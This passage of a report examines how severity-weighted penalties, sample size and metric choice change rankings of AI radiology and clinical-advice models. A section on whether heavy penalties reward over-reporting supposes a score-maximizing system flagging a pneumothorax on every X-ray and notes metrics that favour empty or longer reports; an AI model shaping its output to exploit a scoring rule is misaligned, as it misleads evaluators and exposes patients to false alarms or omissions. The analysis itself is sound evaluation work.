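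All of this applies to scores that add up errors. CRIMSON and NOHARM's weighted F1 divide within each case and then average, so their break-even points can't be calculated from the error totals. Evaluators can find them by recalculating the scores at a range of weights and noting where the order changes.

### How many reports a heavy penalty needs

The counts in the example come from only 100 reports, and another 100 would give different ones. A common assumption for rare, independent events is that their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected count. Multiplying an error by 24 multiplies its variance by 24², or 576. If the observed counts are also the expected ones, the difference between A's and B's penalties at 24 to 1 has this variance:

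60 + 40 + 576 × (2 + 4) = 3,556

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 60 points, while the difference is only 28. In roughly a third of 100-report tests, B would receive the lower penalty even though A has the lower expected penalty. One more dangerous error by A would shrink its lead from 28 points to 4.

A larger test helps because the expected difference grows in proportion to the number of reports, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The last column below shows how many reports per model are needed for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for 95% confidence.

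| Penalty ratio | Leader | Difference per 100 reports | Standard deviation | Variance due to dangerous errors | Reports needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 18 | 10 | 6% | About 130 |
| 4 | B | 12 | 14 | 49% | About 520 |
| 10 | Tie | 0 | 26 | 86% | No number is enough |
| 24 | A | 28 | 60 | 97% | About 1,700 |
| Dangerous errors only | A | 2 | 2.4 | 100% | About 580 |

At 24 to 1, the 6 dangerous errors produce 97% of the variance and the 100 minor ones 3%. The score is then mostly a count of dangerous errors, and such a small count is uncertain. The number of reports needed also depends on how close the penalty is to the break-even ratio. Counting only dangerous errors takes fewer reports than using a ratio of 24, because B's advantage in minor errors no longer offsets part of A's lead.

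If the true difference is as large as in the example, a test of 1,700 reports per model would reach the 95% standard only about half the time. For an 80% chance, evaluators would need about 3,600 reports per model. The radiologists who compared MAIRA-X's reports with human ones graded 600 studies, which was already a large undertaking. Tests with thousands of reports usually have to rely on automated graders, which have the weaknesses in finding omissions described above.

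Real errors also tend to cluster, because a blurred X-ray or an unusual patient can cause several at once. The Poisson figures therefore underestimate how many reports are needed. Testing both models on the same patients can reduce that number.

### Comparing models on the same patients

Most real scores are too complicated for a Poisson formula, so researchers usually estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. From a test set of 100 patients, they draw 100 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the scores on this new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

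Related results have to be drawn together. Wu and colleagues drew whole cases 10,000 times, separately within each medical specialty, and kept the reworded versions of each case together. Drawing the versions individually would have made the intervals too narrow, because results within a case are correlated.

When two models have written reports for the same patients, researchers should bootstrap the difference between their scores. For each draw, they score both models on the same set of patients and subtract. Hard patients then lower both scores, and much of their effect cancels out:

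variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose the two models' penalties in the 24 to 1 example have a correlation of 0.5 across patients. The standard deviation of the difference then falls from about 60 to 43, and the number of reports needed falls from about 1,700 to 900. Overlapping confidence intervals for two models don't prove that they are equally good, because the intervals include the variation between patients that a paired comparison removes.

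Even paired comparisons are imprecise when the test is very small. Schwartz and colleagues used 2,000 shared draws to compare metrics, rather than models, on the 50 patients in ReXVal. CRIMSON matched the radiologists' ordering of pairs of drafts 8.3 percentage points more often than the Schwartz group's own metric did, but the interval ran from 1.4 points in favor of the group's metric to 17.3 points in favor of CRIMSON.

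The bootstrap handles dangerous errors poorly because it can only reuse errors already in the sample. If a model makes none in 100 reports, every draw also contains none, and the interval runs from zero to zero even though the true rate may be higher. Model A makes 2, and if they occur in different reports, about 13% of draws will include neither. For errors this rare, researchers should also report the raw count, with an interval designed for small counts.

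How much certainty a comparison needs depends on its purpose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes an argument that confidence intervals hardly matter for decisions, because someone who must choose between two options should take the one more likely to be better, whether the probability is 51% or 99%. The paper responds that clinicians may reasonably want more assurance before replacing an accepted practice, and that an interval can show whether more research is worthwhile. A hospital that has to buy one of two similar systems could therefore choose A on fairly weak evidence, but the same evidence wouldn't justify claiming on a leaderboard that A is safer.

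### Whether heavy penalties reward over-reporting

A common objection to heavy penalties is that they encourage AI systems to report everything. Suppose missing a pneumothorax costs *r* points and falsely reporting one costs 1. If the probability that it is present is *p*, leaving it out costs *r* × *p* points on average and reporting it costs 1 − *p*. Reporting it is the cheaper choice whenever:

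*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

With *r* at 24, a system trained to maximize its score should report a pneumothorax whenever the probability is above 4%. Given 100 X-rays that each have a 5% probability of showing a pneumothorax, it would report one on all 100, and about 5 of those would be real.

This applies the net-benefit formula in reverse. If a missed pneumothorax is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, reporting all 100 is the right policy. The objection is valid when the score understates the harm of false alarms, which can easily happen. A falsely reported pneumothorax can lead to an unnecessary chest tube, as in the RADPEER example of the newborn. Frequent false alarms may also lead radiologists to ignore the system even when it is right.

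One remedy is to weight the penalty for false findings by severity too. CRIMSON penalizes an invented emergency as much as a missed one. If we ignore its division by the reference's total weight, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, however much more urgent findings weigh than minor ones. NOHARM also weights both kinds of error by severity. A heavy penalty for dangerous errors therefore doesn't have to favor over-reporting if it applies to both false and missed findings.

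However, equal penalties can favor empty reports too much. Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's reports on 150 X-rays with an empty report, counting a tie as half a win. The empty report's win rate was 54.7% under CRIMSON and 10.7% under GREEN. The CRIMSON figure overstates the problem, because an empty report correctly scores 1 on a normal X-ray and ties with any AI report that also finds nothing wrong. If every X-ray had been normal and MAIRA-2 had made no mistakes, the figure would have been 50%. GREEN's figure is low partly because a report scores 0 when nothing matches, so an empty report can never do better than tie.

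A penalty between these extremes may be best for emergencies. If missing a pneumothorax is penalized four times as heavily as inventing one, the threshold for reporting one is a 20% probability. A hospital could set the threshold by deciding how many unnecessary second X-rays it would accept, and could set a different one for findings that lead to surgery.

There is good reason to penalize omissions heavily when scoring consultation advice. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and almost every model had lower recall than precision. Some of these omissions were less serious than the "severe" label suggests, because the grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. Still, the models were much more likely to omit something important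 than to recommend something dangerous.

Rubrics can also favor longer answers. Wu and colleagues tested a correction that lowered an answer's recall in proportion to how much longer it was than the longest reference answer written by experts. The ranking of models barely changed (Spearman's rho above 0.99), so length probably explains little of NOHARM's ranking. That result doesn't extend to scores that don't penalize false statements. When Schwartz and colleagues scored ReXVal's drafts by recall alone, using an AI model's reading of each X-ray as the standard, longer drafts tended to score higher (tau of 0.30). The recall score ordered pairs of drafts correctly 63% of the time when only missed findings counted, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, when false findings counted too.

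Removing every effect of length would be a mistake, though, because thorough reports tend to be longer. In another of their tests, a rule that chose the report with more findings picked the radiologist's over MAIRA-2's on 57% of X-rays. A correction that starts only above a generous length, like the one for NOHARM, is less likely to penalize useful detail.

Evaluators can test a scheme for both incentives before they use it by scoring two dummy reports for every patient, one blank and one listing every common emergency. If the blank report does well, as in the ultrasound scheme, the penalty for omissions is too small, and if the other does well, the penalty for false findings is too small.

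## What published comparisons show about rankings

The cleanest way to test whether severity weighting changes the ranking of real models is to score the same errors twice, once with equal weights and once weighted by severity. Published comparisons seldom do exactly this. Most switch to a different metric, which also changes how findings are matched and how much wording affects the score, so a change in ranking may have little to do with severity.

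### The same errors, counted two ways

The largest comparison that comes close to testing how weighting dangerous errors affects rankings is the ReXrank Challenge, a competition that ended in March 2025. In *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on ReXGradient, a private set of 10,000 chest X-ray studies from 67 US institutions. They measured the share of each model's reports with no "significant" error and the share with no "actionable" error. On abnormal studies, MedVersa had a higher share of reports with no significant error than CXRMate-ED (43.32% vs. 43.05%) but a lower share with no actionable error (11.70% vs. 13.00%).

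The main text doesn't define the two labels, but they are probably cut-offs on FineRadScore's grades. *ReXrank* (2024), which describes the leaderboard behind the competition, gives each report the grade of its worst error, from 1 (not actionable) to 4 (emergent). Suppose "actionable" means grade 2 or higher and "significant" means grade 3 or higher. Every report then starts at 1 and gains a point for each higher grade its worst error reaches, so MedVersa's average on abnormal studies should be:

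1 + 0.883 + 0.567 + share of reports with a grade 4 error = 2.45 + that share

The leaderboard publishes 0.396, the inverse of the average, so the average is 2.53. The two figures match if about 7.5% of the reports contain a grade 4 error, which is plausible. If "significant" meant grade 4 alone, the average would have to be above 3.

On this reading, the two measures sort the reports on abnormal studies into three groups:

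| Model | No actionable error | Worst error actionable, not urgent | Worst error urgent or emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 11.70% | 31.62% | 56.68% |
| CXRMate-ED | 13.00% | 30.05% | 56.95% |
| MAIRA-2 | 10.78% | 31.20% | 58.02% |

*Calculated from the rates in Zhang and colleagues.*

Per 100 reports, MedVersa has 0.27 fewer with an urgent error than CXRMate-ED, but 1.57 more whose worst error is actionable. MedVersa therefore ranks higher only if a report with an urgent error counts more than about 5.8 times (1.57/0.27) as much as one whose worst error is actionable. CRIMSON weights urgent errors 2 times as heavily as actionable ones, and NOHARM weights severe harm 3 times as heavily as moderate harm, so both would put CXRMate-ED ahead.

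That would be an example of severity changing a ranking if the gaps were reliable. Their reliability depends on how many of the 10,000 studies were abnormal, which we can estimate from the published averages. MAIRA-2's average grade was 2.55 on abnormal studies, 1.36 on normal ones and 2.11 overall, so roughly 6,000 studies were abnormal. MedVersa's lead of 0.27 points is therefore about 16 reports, and chance could easily produce a gap of 1.8 points on that measure if the two models' results were independent. CXRMate-ED's lead on the other measure is 1.30 points, or about 78 reports, which is just above the 1.2 points that chance could easily produce.

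The two models are therefore effectively tied on urgent errors, and CXRMate-ED probably has a small advantage once lesser errors count too. For the ranking to reverse, the other model would need a real lead on urgent errors, but there is good evidence only for CXRMate-ED's lead when all errors count.

MedVersa's lead over MAIRA-2 doesn't depend on the weights, because fewer of its reports contain an urgent error and fewer contain an actionable error of any kind. But both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

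The choice of cut-off changes the rates far more than the model rankings. Zhang and colleagues write that even the best models produce "error-free" reports on fewer than 45% of abnormal cases. That figure uses the looser cut-off, and it falls to about 12% with the stricter one.

FineRadScore also seems to rate many errors as urgent that radiologists would not. By its grades, more than half of the reports on abnormal X-rays contain an urgent or emergent error, whereas the radiologists who reviewed MAIRA-X found critical errors in under 5% of its reports. The radiologists were judging a different model on a different mix of patients, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

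### A small reversal judged by radiologists

*EVOKE* (2024) describes a much smaller test, with labels supplied by two radiologists. They compared reports from the paper's own model, EVOKE-224, with those from two older models, R2Gen and CMN, on 50 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of hospital X-rays. The radiologists didn't know which model had written which report. They checked each report for four types of error (a false finding, an omission, a wrong location and a wrong degree of severity) and marked each type as significant, insignificant or absent.

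Adding up the published percentages gives the average number of error types per report, out of a possible four:

| Model | Significant | Insignificant | All | Average place (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOKE-224 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| CMN | 1.24 | 1.10 | 2.34 | 2.00 |
| R2Gen | 1.34 | 0.90 | 2.24 | 2.10 |

*Calculated from the results in EVOKE.*

R2Gen beats CMN when all errors count equally, but the order reverses when only significant errors count. They tie when a significant error counts exactly twice as much as an insignificant one, so nearly every severity-weighted scheme would put CMN ahead. CMN also did slightly better than R2Gen when the radiologists ranked the three reports for each case from best to worst.

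Most of the change comes from omissions. R2Gen left out something significant in 27 of the 50 reports and CMN in 17. CMN significantly misjudged the severity of a finding in 21 reports and R2Gen in 16, which offset half of CMN's advantage on omissions.

These results are uncertain because they come from only 50 reports. R2Gen has 67 significant error types in total and CMN has 62, and chance could easily produce a difference twice that size. The example shows that a very modest weighting ratio can reverse a ranking even with an ordinary mix of errors, but it does not show that CMN is the safer model.

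First place is much more stable. EVOKE-224 makes slightly more insignificant errors than R2Gen but fewer than half as many significant ones, so it leads at any ratio of significant to insignificant error weights a clinician might choose. Its developers ran the test, but they blinded the radiologists to the source of each report.

### The same reports under different metrics

Switching metrics changes models' rankings much more. Zhang and colleagues scored every report in the ReXrank Challenge with eight metrics, and some models' ranks on ReXGradient depend heavily on the metric.

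| Model | RadGraph | RadCliQ | GREEN | FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad-IU | 1 | 1 | 11 | 6= |
| VLCI-IU | 2 | 5 | 3= | 18 |
| MedVersa | 3 | 2 | 3= | 1= |
| MAIRA-2 | 4= | 3 | 5 | 1= |
| Libra | 9= | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| CheXpertPlus-MIMIC | 19 | 17 | 7 | 5 |

*Places among 24 models, calculated from the scores in Zhang and colleagues. An equals sign marks a tie.*

MoERad-IU also ranks first on BLEU and on RaTEScore, another measure of clinical content. Anyone choosing a model by the accuracy-only metrics would probably pick it, but five models rank above it on FineRadScore. VLCI-IU falls from second on RadGraph to eighteenth on FineRadScore, and CheXpertPlus-MIMIC rises from nineteenth to fifth.

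These moves may not be the effect of severity. FineRadScore grades errors by severity and RadGraph doesn't, but they also differ in almost every other way, since RadGraph compares extracted terms and FineRadScore corrects the draft line by line. FineRadScore and GREEN both take some account of severity, yet they rank VLCI-IU differently, with GREEN placing it joint third.

Rank correlation gives a better idea of how much severity might contribute. Across the 24 models, Spearman's rho with FineRadScore is about 0.66 for RadGraph, 0.63 for BLEU, 0.70 for RadCliQ and 0.73 for GREEN. Zhang and colleagues see the weak correlations between older and newer metrics as a sign that the newer ones measure something the older ones miss. That may be right, but two accuracy-only metrics, RadGraph and the similarity score based on CheXbert, correlate about as weakly with each other (rho = 0.69).

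Model rankings change this much between two metrics that both ignore severity, so a change of the same size under a severity-weighted metric is only weak evidence that the weighting caused it.

The top models' FineRadScore results are also very close. The first five score from 0.475 to 0.471, which converts back to an average worst-error grade of 2.11 to 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 4. CheXpertPlus-MIMIC, in fifth place, therefore did almost as well as the first-placed model. VLCI-IU, in eighteenth place, averages 2.22. With 10,000 studies that difference is real, but it is only about a tenth of a grade.

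### Disagreement is greatest on normal X-rays

Across the competition's four data sets, the metrics' rankings differed less for patients who had something dangerous to miss than for patients who did not. This suggests that severity is not the main reason the rankings differ.

| Data set | Studies | Best model's average worst grade | Rho, RadGraph and FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 590 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
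| ReXGradient | 10,000 | 2.11 | 0.66 |
| CheXpert Plus | 62 | 2.72 | 0.79 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2,347 | 2.74 | 0.82 |

*Calculated from the scores in Zhang and colleagues.*

FineRadScore and RadGraph rank the models similarly on MIMIC-CXR, where the errors are most severe, but very differently on IU-Xray, where they are mildest. CheXpertPlus-MIMIC, for example, ranks first on IU-Xray by FineRadScore and twentieth by RadGraph. IU-Xray consists mostly of normal studies. Corbière and colleagues counted an average of 0.65 significant findings per reference report, compared with 2.9 in MIMIC-CXR.

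House style probably explains this. A normal report lists things that look fine, such as clear lungs and a normal-sized heart, and RadGraph rewards listing the same things in similar terms. Models trained on IU-Xray have learned its phrasing. The four models whose names end in "IU" rank first, third, fourth and joint thirteenth on RadGraph for that data set, but only eighth, sixteenth, eighteenth and joint twenty-first on FineRadScore. The comparison covers only four data sets, which also differ in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain if severity is the main cause.

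MoERad-IU's results on ReXGradient support the same conclusion. On normal studies, it had the best scores on BLEU, RadGraph, RadCliQ and RaTEScore. On abnormal studies, it ranked thirteenth on FineRadScore, which grades errors by severity. MedVersa ranked first on abnormal studies, both on FineRadScore and on three accuracy-only metrics: RadGraph, RadCliQ and the CheXbert-based score.

### Which patients are in the test

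The mix of patients can therefore reverse an order without any change in the metric or the weights. MedVersa avoided significant errors on 43.32% of abnormal studies and 89.01% of normal ones. MoERad-IU managed 38.06% and 90.21%. If *a* is the share of abnormal studies, the two models tie when:

43.32*a* + 89.01(1 − *a*) = 38.06*a* + 90.21(1 − *a*)

The two models tie when about 19% of X-rays are abnormal (*a* ≈ 0.19). A screening program in which 10% are abnormal would get more reports free of significant errors from MoERad-IU, while an emergency department would do better with MedVersa. The exact value of *a* at which they tie is uncertain because MoERad-IU leads by only 1.2 points on normal studies.

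Severity weights affect rankings more when the patients in the test set are sicker. A model has few chances to make a dangerous omission on a test set full of normal X-rays, so its ranking will mostly reflect false alarms and phrasing.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models separately at 30 of the institutions. MedVersa came first at several but between seventeenth and twentieth at three others. CXRMate came first at three and twenty-first at another. Differences in patients, equipment and reporting habits may explain some of this variation, and small samples probably explain much of it. The 10,000 studies came from 67 institutions, an average of about 150 each. The margin of error on a model's average worst grade at a site of that size would be larger than the gap between first and eighteenth place in the full test.

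A hospital therefore can't assume that the order on a national leaderboard will hold for its own patients, with or without severity weights.

### When a template beats the models

Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch, their own metric, to compare 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models by significant errors per report. The best X-ray models averaged 0.37 on IU-Xray and 2.08 on MIMIC-CXR, but MIMIC-CXR's patients also have more than four times as many significant findings to get wrong.

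A fixed template, scored in place of an AI report, misses every significant finding but invents none. On chest CT, only two models made fewer significant errors than the template, and only on the CT-RATE data set, where NV-Reason-CT averaged 1.67, nnFoundationViT 1.91 and the template 2.11. On CTRG-Chest, another set of chest CTs, even the best models did worse than the template.

The reason is that the models recovered few findings and added many. They found at most 38% of the significant findings on CT-RATE and at most 25% elsewhere, while adding between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report. To see what those limits mean, take patients with 2.11 significant findings each:

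| Report | Findings missed | Claims invented | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 2.11 | 0 | 2.11 |
| Finds 38%, invents 0.4 | 1.31 | 0.4 | 1.71 |
| Finds 25%, invents 3.2 | 1.58 | 3.2 | 4.78 |

*An illustration using the extremes reported by Corbière and colleagues, not the results of particular models.*

A score based only on the share of findings recovered would rank both models above the template. Counting significant errors of both kinds, missed findings and false ones, puts the second model far below it. This change comes from counting false findings at all, not from weighting them.

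The count doesn't show whether the template is safer, because a hospital that would accept several false alarms to catch one more real emergency might prefer either model to the template, which catches no emergencies.

### A risk score for three models

In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked with physicians to define 12 types of error and assign them low, medium or high risk. They then analyzed the errors of three models, DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent, on 685 MIMIC-CXR cases and combined the results in a risk-weighted score called CREST.

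The design is well suited to the question because an unweighted count of the same labeled errors could be compared with the weighted score. The study's abstract mentions common error patterns and risk profiles for different conditions, but does not rank the models by either measure. Even a clear reversal in rank would be limited evidence, since three models allow only three pairwise comparisons.

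Weights that assign one risk level to each type of error, such as omissions, can change a ranking only when models differ in the types of error they make. Risk levels assigned to individual findings could also separate two models that both make mostly omissions, if one model's omissions are more serious.

### Consultation advice: the same leader on both measures

NOHARM, the benchmark of AI consultation advice, has richer severity labels than any of the imaging comparisons. Its severe-error rates vary about eightfold between models, so the order could change considerably, but the same model stays at the top. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own product, AMBOSS AI LiSA, has both the highest weighted F1 in the study (86.15%) and the lowest severe-error rate (2.9%). AMBOSS has an obvious interest in publicizing this, but the severe-error rate matches the lowest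 figure that Wu and colleagues report.

The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence about the effect of severity weighting than it seems, because the F1 already gives a severe harm 24 times the weight of a mild one. Both measures therefore depend heavily on the same severe errors. A fairer test would compare the weighted F1 with an unweighted F1 on the same advice. Wu and colleagues also found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the best on each measure, so the exact order near the top means little.

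Their comparison with other benchmarks is more informative. They measured how well models' scores on general intelligence and medical knowledge tests predicted NOHARM results, using R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

| Models | R² with weighted F1 | R² with severe-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Top half | 0.20 | 0.09 |

*Medians across benchmarks, from Wu and colleagues.*

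Across the full range of models, those that score higher on accuracy tests also tend to give safer advice, so a buyer could use those tests to rule out the weakest. Among the best models, accuracy scores barely predict which one makes fewer severe errors.

Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when the models being compared are more alike, even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed. If benchmark scores followed a bell curve, the top half would have only about 36% of the full variance, and R² would fall from 0.62 to about 0.37 and from 0.53 to about 0.29. The actual values are lower still, so accuracy and safety may be less closely related among the strongest models. But the top half contains only about a dozen models, so R² could easily be off by that much by chance.

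### Precision and safety give different orders

An earlier version of NOHARM gives a clearer example of models changing rank. It scored models separately on *safety*, which fell as harmful errors accumulated, and *restraint*, the share of recommended actions that experts considered appropriate rather than uncertain. The safety score weighted mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 5 and 25, and capped the total penalty for each case at that of one severe error.

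Across 177 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at middling levels of restraint, a kind of precision, and lower at both ends. Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top for restraint but only in the middle for safety among the models not made by OpenAI. It was also the least complete of that group, meaning it least often made every important recommendation in a case.

Wu and colleagues then changed the models' behavior by telling them either to limit themselves to a few recommendations and avoid harm at all costs, or to maximize benefit and minimize harm. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Loosening the instructions made advice safer from GPT-5, which was already restrained, but less safe from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already permissive.

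Telling a model to avoid harm at all costs could increase harm, because shorter answers leave more out. But models that recommended more actions per case had neither more nor fewer harmful errors overall, so the number of recommendations alone didn't explain the differences between models.

The same study compared AI models with 10 internal medicine physicians on 30 of the cases, and the result again depended on the measure. The physicians matched the models on restraint, so a precision-like score would have rated them equal, but they did worse than the best model on safety and worse than the average model on completeness. Each physician saw 10 cases, without AI tools, and the researchers chose cases on which models had done especially well, especially badly or about average, so the gaps may be a different size in ordinary practice.

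### Publishing both error rates

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* shows how to let readers apply their own penalty. It ranks 20 models on triage decisions for 900 synthetic patients. The penalty is 7 points for failing to escalate a serious case, and 1 point for escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious case for the wrong serious reason.

Serious and harmless cases each make up half of the score. One extra miss per 100 serious patients cancels out the benefit of seven fewer unnecessary escalations per 100 harmless ones. The leaderboard also plots each model's misses against its unnecessary escalations, so a clinic that considers a miss 20 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation can ignore the official ranking.

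For comparison, escalating every patient with the same fixed warning of a possible heart attack scores 0, and escalating everyone while naming the right danger would score 42.7. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but the test can't separate its score from those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The test separates 140 of the 190 pairs of models. That number falls to 86, fewer than half, when the uncertainty accounts for which medical conditions were in the test as well as which patients. Neither count corrects for the number of comparisons. Small changes to the penalty or testing on another 900 patients could reorder the leading group.

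### Penalizing confidence instead of danger

The most widely reported change of leader in AI radiology comes from a different kind of penalty, one based on the model's confidence. RadLE 2.0, a test by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, has models diagnose 200 radiology cases, rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and say "I don't know" if they can't tell. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and declining to answer scores zero.

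Among 16 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, which was the main measure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest at identifying the cases it should hand to a radiologist.

Penalizing confident errors can change which model ranks first. Over 200 cases, the maximum is 2,000 points. A fully confident answer earns 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, and a declined case scores 0. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 110 right would score 1,100 − 900 = 200. A model that gets 90 right and 20 wrong, also with full confidence, and declines the other 90 would score 900 − 200 = 700, despite making 20 fewer correct diagnoses.

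The penalty also changes how models compare with people. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human experts on raw accuracy, but on the confidence-weighted score the experts reached 988.7 points and the best model reached 758. Singh (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported scores of 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists on the first version of the test, which measured accuracy alone.

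RadLE 2.0 does not weight errors by severity, so a confident wrong answer loses the same number of points whether the patient has a ruptured aneurysm or a harmless cyst. Confidence does affect how dangerous an error is, because a doctor is less likely to check a diagnosis that sounds certain, but a model could rank first while making its few confident mistakes on the most urgent cases. The benchmark also tests single diagnoses on difficult cases, not complete reports on a hospital's usual patients.

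The CRASH Lab has announced a full publication that will include a taxonomy of the errors. If the taxonomy grades errors by likely harm to the patient, other researchers could rank the same 16 models on the same answers with and without severity weights.
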